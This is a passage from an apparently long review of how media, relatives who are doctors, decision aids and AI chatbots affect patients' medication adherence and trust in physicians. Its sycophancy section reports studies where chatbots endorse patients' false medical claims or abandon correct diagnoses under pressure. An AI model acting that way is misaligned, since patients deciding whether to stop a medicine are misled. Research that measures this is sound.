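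Evidence from other countries is mostly similar. Matthews and colleagues describe a Danish study in which people new to statins were less likely to collect a second prescription when the news was more negative. In Turkey, the median proportion of days covered fell from 58 per cent in 2012 to 50 per cent in 2013 as articles about statins became more common. This is the largest drop in this literature but among the least reliable, because it compares different years and anything else that changed in 2013 could have contributed.

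### People with a doctor in the family

Unlike media coverage, which is brief and gives everyone the same message, a relative who is a doctor knows the patient and can answer questions for years. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, used Swedish records on 5.9 million people to examine whether those with such access adhered better to 63 official guidelines on medicines. About 149,000 of them were doctors or had a partner, parent or child who was one.

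People with a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines less often than otherwise similar people without one, 50.6 per cent of the time compared with 54.4 per cent. The gap of 3.8 percentage points is estimated precisely (interval 3.5 to 4.1). It was largest among doctors themselves, at 8.4 points. When Finkelstein and colleagues looked only at doctors' relatives, it fell to 1.8 points, which is the better comparison for a patient who gets advice from someone else. Income and education probably do not explain the gap, since better-off people tend to adhere more.

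Most of the guidelines behind these figures combine the prescriber's behaviour with the patient's, so the figures do not quite measure whether patients follow an agreed treatment. Under one guideline, for example, doctors should start children with a respiratory infection on a narrow-spectrum penicillin. If a mother who is a doctor persuades a colleague to prescribe something broader, her son counts as non-adherent even if he takes every dose. The data also include only prescriptions that patients collected.

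The gap also varied between guidelines. It was negative for 41 of the 63 and positive for the other 22, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. People with a doctor in the family were about as likely as everyone else to be taking a statin 12 to 18 months after a heart attack (0.5 points higher, interval −2.1 to 3.0).

Other research on well-informed patients has had mixed results. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of the American military in which physicians, as patients, were only slightly better than other personnel at avoiding low-value care and getting high-value care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found less overtreatment among better-informed patients and studies that found little effect.

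### Why better-informed patients might follow advice less

A patient who understands a guideline may see that following it is not in her interest. Some of the Swedish results fit this explanation. The gap was widest for antibiotics (5.2 points), where the guidelines favour narrower drugs to protect public health but an individual patient may prefer a stronger one. In pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points for drugs that women should take only when clearly needed, but 1.2 points for drugs they should not take at all.

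But among the guidelines for older people and for specific diagnoses, the gap was 3.4 points for those with the strongest evidence and 3.7 points for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. If knowledge mainly helped people to ignore weak advice, the gap should have nearly disappeared where the evidence was strong. Overconfidence could produce the observed pattern. Finkelstein and colleagues note that patients tend to do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines, but also that Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall. They do not claim to know whether the lower adherence helped or harmed patients.

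Fear of side effects is another likely reason, and patients need no special understanding to feel it. After a thyroid drug's formula changed, New Zealand television covered the complaints, and reports of side effects then rose most for the symptoms the coverage had mentioned. If the woman on the statin had watched *Catalyst* the week before her thighs began to ache, she might have blamed the tablets for an ache that came from digging. She might also have noticed a real side effect she would otherwise have put down to age.

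The statin studies offer a rough test of whether patients stopped for good reasons. One of the *BMJ* articles suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk. That argument did not apply to people who had already had a heart attack, yet their odds of stopping rose by about as much as everyone else's. This suggests that many patients concluded only that statins were suspect.

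The Australian results are a little more encouraging. Statin dispensing fell by 6.0 per cent among people who took no other heart medicines and no diabetes medicines, but by 1.9 per cent among people on diabetes medicines, for whom stopping is riskier. Some of the patients who stopped may have been at low enough risk for stopping to be reasonable. Schaffer and colleagues could not check this because the dispensing records do not include blood pressure or smoking.

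Both teams calculated the harm rather than observing it. Schaffer and colleagues used published figures showing that between 21 and 40 people must take a statin for five years to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event. They estimate that the programme affected 60,897 Australians. If all of them stayed off their statins, there would be between 1,522 and 2,900 extra events. Matthews and colleagues estimate 2,173 to 6,372 extra events in the UK over ten years, depending on how many people restart. Neither team subtracted any benefit from stopping, such as relief from muscle pain, or could tell whether patients knew what they were giving up. The studies therefore make it likely that some of the non-adherence was unwarranted, but they don't show how much.

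### Decision aids and patient education

Information does not always lower adherence. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain a choice, give the evidence on each option and help patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review, covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants. According to *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?*, a summary of the review, the aids nearly doubled the proportion of patients who understood their chances accurately and cut the proportion who were passive in the decision by about 30 per cent. They did not increase regret or distress.

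Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* covers 209 studies but describes the evidence on whether patients kept to the option they chose as still inadequate. Most researchers designed these trials to improve decisions and had no particular reason to track what patients did afterward.

*What information is used in treatment decision aids?* describes a trial in which a decision aid made no difference to statin adherence or to what patients knew. Another trial gave 100 American women at risk of fractures either a one-page sheet showing their personal risk with and without medication, or an ordinary review of their bone scan. More of the women with the sheet started treatment. Adherence after six months was similarly high in both groups, but more of the women with the sheet took over 80 per cent of their medicine. According to *Decision aids to help older people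 make health decisions*, trust in the clinician did not differ between the groups. In a British trial of 175 people with diabetes who were considering insulin, those with an aid knew more and had less decisional conflict, but their blood sugar control was no different.

These results are hard to compare directly with the media studies, because a decision aid changes who starts treatment, and a patient who declines a statin at the outset does not count as non-adherent. A decision aid also gives benefits as well as harms, and patients often go through it with a clinician who can answer questions. In the trials where better communication at hospital discharge raised adherence, the information also came from the people responsible for the patient's care. No trial in this literature gave some patients balanced information and others one-sided information and then compared their refills, so it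 is uncertain how much of the contrast with the media studies comes from balance and how much from the clinician's involvement.

### The range of effects

The table shows the main results from prescription and pharmacy records. If each user collects one pack a month, a 2.6 per cent fall in dispensing is roughly equivalent to 2.6 fewer patients collecting their medicine each month for every 100 users.

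| Outside information | Change in adherence | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| *Catalyst*, Australia (Schaffer and colleagues) | 2.6% fewer statins dispensed | At least 8 months |
| News story, Australia, 2012 (Schaffer and colleagues) | 2.0% fewer statins dispensed | About a year |
| Press coverage, UK (Matthews and colleagues) | About 0.8 more prescriptions per 100 not renewed | Up to 6 months |
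| Doctor in the close family, Sweden (Finkelstein and colleagues) | 3.8 points lower, or 1.8 without doctors themselves | A standing difference |
| Press coverage, Turkey (cited by Matthews and colleagues) | Days covered 8 points lower, with no control group | Unknown |

The British figure understates the total effect because it applies at every renewal. Among people who renew every two months, about 2 extra people per 100 would stop over six months, though some would restart. Excluding the Turkish result, the effects are mostly falls of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

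Converting the survey results to percentage points requires a cruder method. If about half of patients adhere, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in their tendency to adhere changes the share who do by about 4 percentage points. The overall association that Lim and colleagues found (−0.16) therefore corresponds to about 6 points lower adherence among searchers, while each step up in searching in the survey by Xu and colleagues corresponds to about 7 points higher adherence. Because these associations run in opposite directions and neither study checked whether patients took their medicine, the record-based figures are a better baseline for thinking about chatbots.

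Those figures are averages over whole groups, including people who never saw the coverage or never asked their relative for advice. The effect on people who took in the information was probably much larger. Schaffer and colleagues cite a National Heart Foundation survey of 1,094 Australians on cholesterol medicines, in which 11 per cent of those who had watched *Catalyst* said they had stopped taking them and another 12 per cent said they had stopped and then restarted. Some of these people would have stopped anyway, but even if only half of the 11 per cent stopped because of the programme, that would be about twice the fall in dispensing among all users.

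## Why a chatbot may affect patients differently from a search engine

Unlike a television programme or a forum thread, a chatbot writes a new answer to each patient's question, and the patient can reply. These features could help keep a patient on a treatment, but they could also help persuade the patient to stop it, so it is uncertain how well the earlier research applies to chatbots.

Suppose a 70-year-old man agreed with his doctor two weeks ago to take ramipril, a common medicine for high blood pressure. He now feels dizzy when he stands up. It is Sunday evening, and he types "ramipril dizziness" into a search engine. The results include the manufacturer's leaflet, with dizziness among dozens of side effects, a health service page that recommends getting up slowly, and a forum where a woman describes how much better she felt after stopping. He has to decide which of these applies to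 him. (Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, so the comparison here is with searching as it was in the earlier studies.)

He could instead ask a chatbot: "I'm 70 and started ramipril two weeks ago. I get dizzy when I stand up. Should I stop taking it?" A good answer would explain that his blood pressure is dropping briefly when he stands, and that this is common in the first weeks and often passes. It would advise him to get up slowly, to phone the surgery before stopping the tablets, and to get urgent help if he faints. A worse answer could also be accurate, but it would list fifteen side effects, from a cough to kidney failure, and suggest raising any concerns with his doctor.

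### One answer, fitted to the patient

A search engine's results page shows reassuring and frightening links side by side. A chatbot combines them into one answer, so the patient may not see that the sources disagree. If a patient asks about dizziness from his tablets and the answer doesn't exaggerate the danger, he will probably keep taking them. Several of the people Ding and Wang interviewed found ordinary searches fragmentary and frightening, and felt calmer after asking a chatbot. Others, who tended to put off medical care, decided to seek it because of a chatbot's answer. But all the interviewees were chatbot users who had volunteered, and two-thirds were 25 or younger, so they may not be typical of people on long-term medicines.

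A chatbot's single answer can also do more harm, because the patient has no other results to compare it with. The chatbot may compete more directly with the doctor, too. Chen and colleagues point out that generative AI, unlike a newspaper or a search engine, interprets information and often recommends a course of action, as a doctor does. In Ding and Wang's survey, 546 Chinese chatbot users rated their trust in chatbots as a source of health information at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for search engines and 3.82 for physicians.

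The chatbot can also use the details the man gives. If he adds that he has had diarrhoea since Friday, a good answer would include a warning that ramipril can harm a dehydrated person's kidneys, and advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor that day whether to pause it. He might then miss some doses for a good reason. If he forgets to mention the diarrhoea, the answer will still seem personal because it refers to his age and his tablets, and he may trust it as he would a doctor who had examined him.

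Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models descriptions of 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which the American regulator has approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. When the question was simply what the models would recommend, they named it in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians, 36 per cent to relatives and 18 per cent to patients. When the patient asked specifically about medicines, the figure rose to 79 per cent.

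This matters for shared decision-making because a patient who asks an open question may not hear about an option that the same model would give his doctor. However, Flathers and colleagues wrote the clinicians' versions in medical shorthand and the patients' versions in casual, misspelt prose, so writing style may explain part of the gap.

### Follow-up questions at any hour

After the first answer, the man can ask what would happen if he halved the dose, or why he needs ramipril when he felt well before starting it. Some of Ding and Wang's interviewees used chatbots like this after appointments to understand why a doctor had recommended a medicine or test, and some became less suspicious that their doctors were overprescribing. Follow-up questions could therefore increase both trust and adherence, even if the doctor had no time to explain. But a patient can also keep asking until he gets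 the answer he wants, and each question about risks can produce another warning.

Doubts about a medicine often arise when the surgery is closed. If a man worries on Sunday evening that his tablets are making him dizzy, a chatbot's answer might stop him from skipping Monday's tablet. It might also replace his phone call to the surgery on Monday, so his doctor would not hear about the dizziness and could not lower the dose.

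For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks. The patients used chatbots at many stages of their care to understand medical terms, communicate with clinicians, negotiate decisions and get emotional support. By contrast, the trials of online searching tested only a few minutes' use in a waiting room. Patients who consult a chatbot whenever they have a doubt could be affected, for better or worse, for much longer.

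### Warmth and sycophancy

Someone who skips tablets may find it easier to admit this to a patient, friendly chatbot than to a doctor, and may then get useful advice. But a rushed doctor may seem cold by comparison. Warmth can also make a chatbot's answers worse. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that models trained to be warmer more often validated users' incorrect beliefs.

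Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Search engines have a weaker version of the problem, since someone who searches for "ramipril dangers" will mostly find pages about dangers. Unlike a search engine, though, a chatbot may withdraw a correct answer because the user objects to it.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models, which anyone can download, endorsed a simulated user's false claims about 500 medical questions. When the user was a layperson, the models endorsed the claim in 2.0 per cent of trials if it came in the first message and 5.1 per cent if it challenged a correct answer. Across all types of user, the rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4 per cent for the best model to 14.1 per cent for the worst. The first-message and challenge rates are not strictly comparable, because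 the challenges came only after correct answers, and an earlier study cited in the paper found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

Manoranjan and colleagues found much higher rates. In their simulations, a patient described symptoms to one of nine models and then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis, without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when it was a close alternative to the right one. The rates for close alternatives were lower for the two models from the free versions of the most widely used chatbots, at 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When patients only expressed mild doubt, without suggesting an illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65 per cent of conversations on average.

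The rates probably differ so much because diagnosing a difficult case leaves more room for doubt than answering a factual question, and because Manoranjan and colleagues applied pressure three times instead of once. Questions about side effects may fall in between. Neither study simulated a patient who wanted to stop a prescribed medicine, so neither rate is an estimate of the risk that a chatbot would encourage the man to stop ramipril.

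Sycophancy could still affect his decision. If he writes, "I think this drug is doing me more harm than good," a sycophantic chatbot will give him reasons to stop. If he writes that he is determined to continue, the chatbot will encourage him, even if his dizziness is bad enough that he should call the doctor. If his doctor has dismissed a real side effect, the chatbot's agreement may help him raise it again. Sycophancy should therefore strengthen whatever inclination a patient already has. People who ask about side effects are often thinking of stopping, so sycophancy seems more likely to lower adherence than raise it.

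### Developers' rules for medical answers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the company instructed its models to give medical information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional" and to include a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek professional help, or both (OpenAI, 2025).

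One of OpenAI's examples resembles the man's question. A user gets dizzy after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that blood pressure can drop on standing, lists certain medicines among the causes, suggests getting up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. OpenAI rejects the answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" (the medical name for this drop in pressure) because it is a definite diagnosis.

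A model that follows this rule should tell the man that ramipril may be the cause, but leave his doctor to decide whether he should stop taking it. That is sensible as long as the model also tells him not to stop before speaking to his doctor. If it only lists possible causes and risks, it gives him reasons to worry without helping him decide what to do that evening.

In late 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical questions. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, and that the line in OpenAI's usage policy about advice that "requires a license" was not new. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's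 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in practice.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, emphasizes frankness more. It wants Claude to be like "a brilliant friend" with a doctor's knowledge, and to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. But developers do not always succeed in training models to follow their rules. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy.

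Chen and colleagues think developers' fear of being sued also affects chatbots' answers. They report that OpenAI's April 2025 guidelines listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. A developer could be blamed for the side effects of a medicine its chatbot recommends, whereas patients and health systems pay for unnecessary tests. Chen and colleagues argue that this systematically biases the advice against medicines and towards tests. The conversations in their hospital experiment fit that pattern.

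The audit by Flathers and colleagues suggests the pattern is not universal. The models recommended 85 per cent of the treatments and other resources they named and advised against 9 per cent, but warnings were common. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it was not a first choice. Patients also got fewer practical details than clinicians. Answers to clinicians gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of lisdexamfetamine, compared with 4 of 265 in answers to patients and relatives.

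Two audits of disclaimers seem to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that disclaimers fell from 26.3 per cent of answers to medical questions in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. But *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026), which put 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025, found that 97 per cent of the answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional.

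The audits probably measured different things, since a model can tell a patient to see a doctor without stating that it is not one. Flathers and colleagues counted the two separately and found that 85 per cent of answers advised consulting a professional, but only 11 per cent stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified.

Patients may give little weight to advice to see a doctor when it appears in almost every answer. A third of Reis and colleagues' questions described problems that needed only self-care at first, although the models gave more urgent advice in more serious cases. Reis and colleagues also excluded anyone already being treated for the problem, so they did not test a case like the man's. The advice may help him stay on treatment if he can phone his doctor on Monday, but he must decide for himself in the meantime if he has to wait three weeks. A disclaimer may not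 make him more cautious, since *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion.

### Interpreter or rival authority

Ding and Wang see the chatbot mainly as an interpreter between patient and physician. They think it can increase trust in the physician, either by giving a matching assessment, which reassures the patient that the physician is right, or by helping the patient understand the physician's reasoning. Chen and colleagues see it as closer to a rival. They argue that it gives patients a second source of judgement, which may weaken the physician's authority and so reduce adherence.

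Both views could be right about different consultations. Trust may rise when the chatbot and the doctor agree and fall when they disagree, as it fell for Ding and Wang's interviewee with shingles. The average effect then depends on how often they disagree. Suppose each agreement raises trust by 1 point and each disagreement lowers it by 4. Trust would then rise on average as long as they disagreed in fewer than 20 per cent of consultations. A directional chatbot would disagree most often with doctors who prescribe a lot, and the resulting loss of trust might sometimes be deserved.

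Three predictions follow from the features described above, whichever view is right:

1. Among patients who ask about a side effect, those who get an explanation of how common it is, how long it lasts and what to do will have a higher proportion of days covered after 90 days than those who get a long list of warnings.
2. Patients who already want to stop a medicine will stop more often after using a sycophantic chatbot than after searching online, while those who want to continue will stop less often. The average for the whole group could hide both effects.
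3. The effect on adherence will last as long as patients keep consulting the chatbot, instead of fading within months as it did after media coverage of statins.

The two views lead to different predictions in two other cases:

4. When a chatbot contradicts a clinician who is right, and the clinician then explains why, the interpreter view predicts that the patient's trust and intended compliance will recover fully. The rival-authority view predicts that they will stay lower than among similar patients who did not use a chatbot.
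5. When a clinic offers a chatbot to a random half of its patients, the interpreter view predicts that adherence in that half will be the same or higher. The rival-authority view predicts that it will be lower, perhaps by the 2 to 4 percentage points found in most of the earlier studies of prescription records.

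## What surveys and interviews with chatbot users report

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health, often before or after seeing a clinician. In a survey of Chinese users, those who thought highly of the chatbot's answers also tended to trust their physicians more. These findings rely on self-reports, mostly from people who had chosen to use a chatbot. They are fairly good evidence of how patients use chatbots, but much weaker evidence on whether chatbots change adherence or trust.

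### How many people use chatbots for health

In three American polls, between 25 and 34 per cent of adults reported using AI for health. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report 25 per cent, from a Gallup and West Health survey of more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information in the past year, 29 per cent for physical health and 16 per cent for mental health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34 per cent used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes.

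Use is probably growing, but the polls are a poor measure of how fast. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that 22 per cent of adults in an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Part of the rise to 34 per cent may come from the new question, which lists eight purposes and so reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

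Kikuchi and colleagues found that 17 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots for health, compared with 44 per cent of those under 30. The 70-year-old man with the blood pressure tablets is therefore more typical of people on long-term medicines than of chatbot users. If chatbots change adherence among their users, the change across all patients on long-term medicines will be much smaller for now.

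In a UK survey by researchers at King's College London, 15 per cent of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service (King's Health Partners, 2026). The survey covered 2,093 adults in March 2026, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* lists the main reasons as convenience (46 per cent), curiosity (45 per cent) and doubt about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP (39 per cent). A quarter cited long NHS waits.

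### Before, after and instead of appointments

The polls' percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different groups. For example, 22 per cent of American adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the same result as 42 per cent of chatbot users, which is about 65 per cent of those who use chatbots for health. The table shows which group each of the main results refers to.

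| What people reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI because they like to research before seeing a doctor | 59% | Americans who used AI for health in the past 30 days (Raynes and Maese) |
| Used AI because they like to research after seeing a doctor | 56% | The same group |
| Asked about medication side effects | 46% | The same group |
| Skipped a visit because of AI advice | 14% | The same group |
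| Felt more confident talking to a clinician | 46% | Americans who have used AI for health (Raynes and Maese) |
| Use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | All American adults (Kikuchi and colleagues) |
| Saw a doctor or other provider after asking AI about physical health | 58% | 407 Americans who asked in the past year (KFF) |
| Saw a mental health professional after asking AI about mental health | 42% | 234 Americans who asked in the past year (KFF) |
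| Decided against seeking a professional opinion | 21% | British people who used a chatbot for health advice (King's Health Partners) |

Users' questions about side effects matter most for adherence. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections, told the Associated Press that when she has a symptom, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor (PBS, 2026). None of the polls reports what people like her then did with their medicine.

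It is also hard to tell how many of the people who did not see a clinician needed to. Some 42 per cent of those who asked AI about their physical health did not see a clinician afterwards, but many may have asked about a cold or a sore knee. KFF did not ask whether they would have seen one if they had not used AI. Among the British users, 20 per cent said the chatbot had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion, which was appropriate if the problem was minor.

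The finding about confidence is encouraging because patients who feel able to ask questions can take more part in shared decision-making. But users may overrate the chatbot's help, as users of the symptom-checking app in the Berlin trial seem to have done. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* shows that the pollsters asked whether AI had *ever* made people more confident, so one good experience was enough for a yes.

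### Gallup's estimate of 14 million people who skipped a visit

Raynes and Maese project that 14 million American adults skipped a visit within 30 days because of AI advice. This doesn't fit the other figures in their article. A quarter of American adults is about 66 million people, and 14 per cent of that is about 9 million. A projection of 14 million would require a group of 100 million, or nearly two-fifths of adults.

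The 14 per cent who reported skipping a visit are probably a share of a larger group than the 25 per cent who said they had used AI for health. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 answers to the question about skipped visits, over two-fifths of the sample. The results on side effects also suggest a larger group. Among recent users, 46 per cent had asked about side effects, while West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives 18 per cent, apparently for all adults. If both figures are right, recent users make up 18 ÷ 46, or about 39 per cent, of adults. Fourteen per cent of that group is about 14 million people.

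More people told Gallup they had used AI for health in the past month than said they had ever used it. Gallup does not explain the discrepancy, but the wording of the questions probably caused it. Someone who asked for a low-salt recipe might say no to a general question about healthcare advice and yes to a specific one about nutrition, which was the most common topic. The figures may also include people who never talked to a chatbot, because 55 per cent of users named AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries.

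The estimate of 14 million is therefore consistent with a wider definition of use, under which about 5 per cent of adults skipped a visit in a month. The figure is a count of people, not visits, and depends on their own judgement that they would otherwise have made the visit.

### Two paths from chatbot quality to trust in physicians

Ding and Wang measured trust in clinicians with a full scale, which the polls did not do. They first interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used chatbots to interpret symptoms or get health advice. Most said that chatbots had strengthened or at least not harmed their trust in physicians, either by agreeing with the physician ("diagnosis validation") or by explaining the physician's reasoning ("diagnosis comprehension").

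One interviewee, a patient with persistent stomach pain, suspected a virus that was widely covered in the news. The chatbot and the physician both gave recent meals as the more likely cause. Because their answers matched each other and differed from the patient's, the patient accepted the diagnosis more readily and trusted the physician more.

In January 2026, Ding and Wang tested these ideas in an online survey of 546 adults. All had asked a chatbot about symptoms and seen a clinician in the previous six months. They rated the quality of the chatbot's explanations, how well its assessments matched their physicians', how much it helped them understand their physicians, and how much they trusted physicians. Each measure averaged several items scored from 1 to 5.

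The coefficients below show how many points higher one rating was, on average, when another was one point higher, after allowing for the other measures in the model. Multiplying the coefficients for the two steps in a path gives the association through that path.

| Path from chatbot quality to trust in physicians | First step | Second step | Association with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through diagnosis validation | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.17) |
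| Through diagnosis comprehension | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.13 (interval 0.07 to 0.19) |
| Directly | | | 0.25 (interval 0.15 to 0.34) |
| Total | | | 0.48 |

Respondents who rated the chatbot one point higher trusted physicians about half a point more, and the two paths account for roughly half of that difference. In a separate analysis, people who gave the chatbot one point more for helping them judge their symptoms sensibly scored 0.35 points higher on how active a part they reported taking in consultations.

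Even if these associations are causal, they suggest only a small effect on adherence through trust. If a patient found that the chatbot matched her physician much less often, and her validation score fell from 4 to 2, her trust would fall by 0.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Given the correlation of 0.14 that Birkhäuer and colleagues found between trust and health behaviours, her adherence would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 2 percentage points if half of patients adhere.

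### Why the survey cannot show that chatbots raise trust

Ding and Wang surveyed only people who had used a chatbot, so they could not compare users with similar non-users. Their model relates trust in physicians to respondents' opinion of the chatbot and leaves out how often they used it. If using a chatbot had lowered every respondent's trust by half a point, the coefficients would be the same, because the differences between respondents would not change. The survey therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise trust, lower it or have no effect.

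Trust in a doctor could also influence trust in a chatbot. A patient who trusts her doctor may conclude that the chatbot is good when it agrees with him. One cancer patient described almost exactly this to Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*. Her confidence in AI grew over several appointments because its answers usually matched her physician's, though she still trusted the physician more.

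Ding and Wang's published correlations fit the reversed order, in which trust in physicians comes first and the chatbot's perceived quality is the result, at least as well. In that order, validation and comprehension account for about 0.30 of a total association of 0.49, in standardised units, compared with about 0.24 in the original order. The calculation can't show which came first, but because the reversed order fits at least as well, finding two significant paths is not evidence for the direction Ding and Wang propose.

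The survey method could also have produced some of the association. Each person answered all the questions in one sitting, mostly by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. People who tend to agree, or who feel positive about health care in general, would rate both the chatbot and the physician highly. All fifteen correlations between the six main measures were positive and fell between 0.44 and 0.63, as one would expect if such a general tendency affected the answers.

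Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, education, chronic illness or anything else that might affect both ratings. For example, about one in nine respondents had a healthcare qualification, which might help them understand a chatbot's answers and also lead them to think well of physicians. The chatbot conversation and the medical visit could also concern different illnesses, such as a rash and back pain, in which case the validation score would be only a general impression. Ding and Wang acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as associations.

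The interviews are better evidence than the survey that agreement with a chatbot can raise trust in a particular physician, because interviewees described the order of events, but they can't show how often this happens. The disagreements interviewees described were mostly small, such as a different choice of medicine, and usually led them to ask questions or see another physician. The survey did not cover specific disagreements, so it provides little evidence about the cases in which trust is most likely to fall.

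### Telling the clinician

Patients often don't tell clinicians about their chatbot use, as was the case with online searches. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 patients and parents, mostly in the United States, for *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*. Ninety of them (78 per cent) had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. However, 52 of the 115 had never used AI for the disease, so they probably had nothing to discuss. If all 23 people who reported a discussion were users, 40 of the 63 users (63 per cent) had not had one.

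A survey limited to users gives a similar figure. Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 403 people in Saudi Arabia through social media. Of the 383 who answered the question, 66 per cent had not told a physician or other health professional about their AI use. Both samples consist of volunteers, and some respondents may have had no appointment at which to mention it. Still, clinicians are probably unaware of most of their patients' chatbot use.

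Several of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their chatbot use from their doctors and presented what they had learned as their own thoughts. One feared being treated differently if the doctor took it as distrust. Those who told their physicians generally said they received fuller explanations in return, and Ding and Wang suggest that patients overestimate how much resistance they would meet. That may be too optimistic, because patients with approachable doctors are probably more willing to speak up.

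Reactions in other studies were mixed. Among the Saudi users who had told a professional, about half got no comment, 28 per cent got a warning and 19 per cent got encouragement. In the rare-disease survey, 14 people reported support and 9 reported scepticism. A man with stomach cancer told Alemdar and colleagues that his physician threw the paper down in front of him and said ChatGPT should check him instead. Another patient's physician said he used AI himself when necessary.

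### Questions between cancer appointments

Alemdar and colleagues interviewed 20 patients in July 2026 at an oncology clinic in Antalya, Turkey. All had received their diagnosis within the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. At first they mostly asked about test results. One woman uploaded her biopsy report before her appointment and learned from the chatbot that she had cancer.

After treatment began, the patients started asking about side effects. One woman asked a chatbot whether her headaches and diarrhoea were normal during chemotherapy because she did not want to keep bothering her physician. Another asked about pain when she could not reach her physician, and was relieved to learn the likely cause. Such reassurance might help a patient continue a difficult treatment. It could also delay a call she ought to make to her physician, since severe diarrhoea during chemotherapy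 can cause dangerous dehydration.

The relief was usually temporary, and patients felt properly reassured only after talking to their physician. One woman lay awake until morning after reading a chatbot's frightening answer. After her physician comforted her, she stopped asking ChatGPT about illness. The chatbot's answer seems to have made her rely more on her physician.

The interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of the patients, so patients who had lost trust in their treatment, or had changed it without telling their doctor, might not have said so. Alemdar and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by inviting criticism and having other researchers analyse the transcripts, but the favourable comments about physicians still deserve somewhat less weight.

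### How often people act on the advice

People often act on chatbots' advice even when they say they do not fully trust it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health in the past year. Thirty of those users (48 per cent) had followed its advice, and 12 (19 per cent) had checked it elsewhere. For search engines, 63 per cent had followed the advice and 50 per cent had checked it elsewhere.

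People used search engines more than chatbots, so they had more chances during the year to follow or check what they found. This is a simpler explanation than Yun and Bickmore's view that people were more cautious with chatbots, which doesn't fit with their checking chatbot advice less often. With only 63 chatbot users, the true share who followed the advice could be anywhere from about 36 to 61 per cent. Only 17 of them had asked about medicines, while 21 had asked about diet and 21 about fitness, so "following advice" may often have meant changing what they ate or how they exercised. Chatbots have also improved so much since May 2024 that people may now respond to them differently.

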